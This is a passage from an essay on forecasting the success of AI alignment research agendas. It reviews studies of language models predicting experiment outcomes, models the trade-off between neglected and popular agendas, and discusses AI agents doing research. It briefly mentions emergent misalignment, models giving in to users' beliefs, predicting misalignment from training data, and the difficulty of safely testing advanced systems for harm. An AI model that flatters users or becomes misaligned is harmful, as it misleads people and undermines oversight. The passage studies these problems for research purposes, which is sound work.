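*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. After training, the model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data and left out pairs with nearly equal scores. Both studies took their correct answers from published results. Since re-tests have found that many papers use weak baselines, the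 models may partly have learned which method a paper is likely to favour.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the experiments themselves. Five models predicted how 269 changes would affect scores on eight prediction tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and the $R^2$ between its predictions and the real results was 0.49. It underestimated large effects, typically predicting a change of 1.2 standard deviations when the real change was 2. The study had no human forecasters. Half of the changes were meant to lower the score, which probably made the direction easier to guess than for ordinary proposals.

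In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank proposed changes to how AI systems are trained or run. Giving the models records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with the records beat the strongest without them. Alignment researchers could therefore improve forecasts by publishing logs of what they tried, including the failures.

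Choosing which experiments to run is a step closer to choosing an agenda. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 human experts and a range of AI models the same eight research problems and a fixed computing budget. A separate AI system wrote all the code, so the test measured the choice of experiments. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computation as the best model needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, the problems were chosen to give quick feedback, and participants were told which problem to solve.

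The results were weaker when AI agents also had to choose the questions. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, and other AI systems attempted all of them. The agents' forecasts beat a base rate. Their top choices were better than random picks, but there was no evidence that they were better than the first experiment each agent listed.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a model's training data to predict, significantly better than chance, whether the model will become misaligned. This could help a developer reject a dangerous dataset before training. The success of a research agenda is harder to forecast because it depends on years of work, including ideas that nobody has had yet.

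### Do lessons from capabilities research carry over?

There is a good case that findings from other machine learning subfields apply to alignment. Alignment researchers use the same networks and publish at many of the same conferences as other machine learning researchers, so noisy tests, weak baselines and selective reporting should affect their work too. The main argument against this is that alignment researchers get much poorer feedback than researchers in other subfields.

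*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) develops this objection. Developers can directly measure whether a model has become better at programming, but nobody can safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply about the real system. The paper includes choosing between research directions among the tasks where human judgment is unreliable. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, because experiments contradicted it, but in alignment the decisive contradiction might come only after a dangerous system is in use.

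This makes capabilities research a poor guide to agendas that aim to control much more capable future systems. The objection is weaker for failures researchers can already measure. The methods Chen and colleagues found using benchmarks usually reduced bad behaviour in the audit too, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The base rate is uncertain because there are few independent replications. In the worked example, the 27% chance of success given a surge depends on a base rate of 20%, the share of all agendas that delivered. With the same surge rates, the chance would be 7% if the base rate were 5%, and 50% if it were 40%.

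Access to frontier models also matters. Emergent misalignment was especially strong in GPT-4o and, among open models, in one with 32 billion parameters, so a group limited to very small models might have underestimated it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access for outside researchers. Without it, an agenda can attract many academic papers even though only people at a few companies can run the decisive test.

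A forecast that an agenda will succeed can also come true because of general progress rather than the agenda itself, as when truthfulness scores rise with model size. Comparing the same model with and without a method removes this problem for current systems, but it can't show whether the next generation would have improved without the method.

### Neglected agendas or popular ones?

Even if a surge in attention is a good sign for an agenda, the next researcher may achieve more elsewhere. If an agenda's progress is proportional to $N^{\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ measures crowding, as in the idea production function, then one more researcher adds progress roughly proportional to $\lambda N^{\lambda-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the extra researcher adds five times as much to an agenda with four people as to one with 100.

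In the worked example, a surging agenda was only 1.9 times as likely to deliver as one without a surge (27% compared with 14%). If both agendas would be equally valuable if they delivered, and the chance of delivery multiplies the value of the work, the small agenda without a surge is the better choice unless $\lambda$ is above about 0.8. The estimate of $\lambda$ for chess programs was 0.39, which favours the small agenda, but the interval for computer vision was wide enough to support either choice.

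O'Brien and colleagues add that funders without good guidance may favour the most visible laboratories and crowd out less publicised but more useful work. RLHF seems to support this claim, since it had few papers just before its success. But it is a hand-picked example, and most other small agendas of that time may have deserved the little attention they received.

Supporters of choosing popular agendas can reply that an agenda may be small because well-informed researchers tried it and left. A very small group may also lack the software, mentors and colleagues that newcomers need, in which case extra people would make each other more productive. Popular agendas also attract critics. Three groups tested sparse autoencoders against simple methods within about a year, while a weak method in a neglected area might go unchallenged for much longer.

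A funder can make a small grant for a decisive test of a neglected idea without settling this argument first. The test costs little compared with hiring a large team, and other funders can use the result too.

### When AI systems do the research

All of these calculations measure effort by counting people, which is becoming less accurate. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers used for experiments. An agenda with three human researchers using AI researchers could therefore receive more effort than one with 30 human researchers, and a staff survey would not show it.

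The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed methods, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. More relevant to forecasting, expert guidance on where to start added little for this kind of problem. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

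Human attention still influenced the agents through the papers they read. For one failure, giving in to users' beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach from an earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. Kanke found similar clustering. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether working alone or as a team. AI agents could therefore keep working on a popular agenda after people have lost interest in it.

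AI-written results may also be less independent than their number suggests. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same training are likely to make related mistakes. If $n$ results have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Fifty papers with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about three. A surge of 50 papers from 50 separate human groups would usually be better evidence than 50 from copies of one model.

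People still appear to set research agendas and budgets. Kanke cites a 2026 METR assessment of four leading AI companies that found no sign of agents doing so at any of them. Human attention may therefore remain a reasonable guide to which agendas companies pursue, even as it becomes a worse measure of how much work each one receives. Agents are easiest to use where a computer can score the result, so agendas with good benchmarks may speed up while those without them continue to depend on human researchers.
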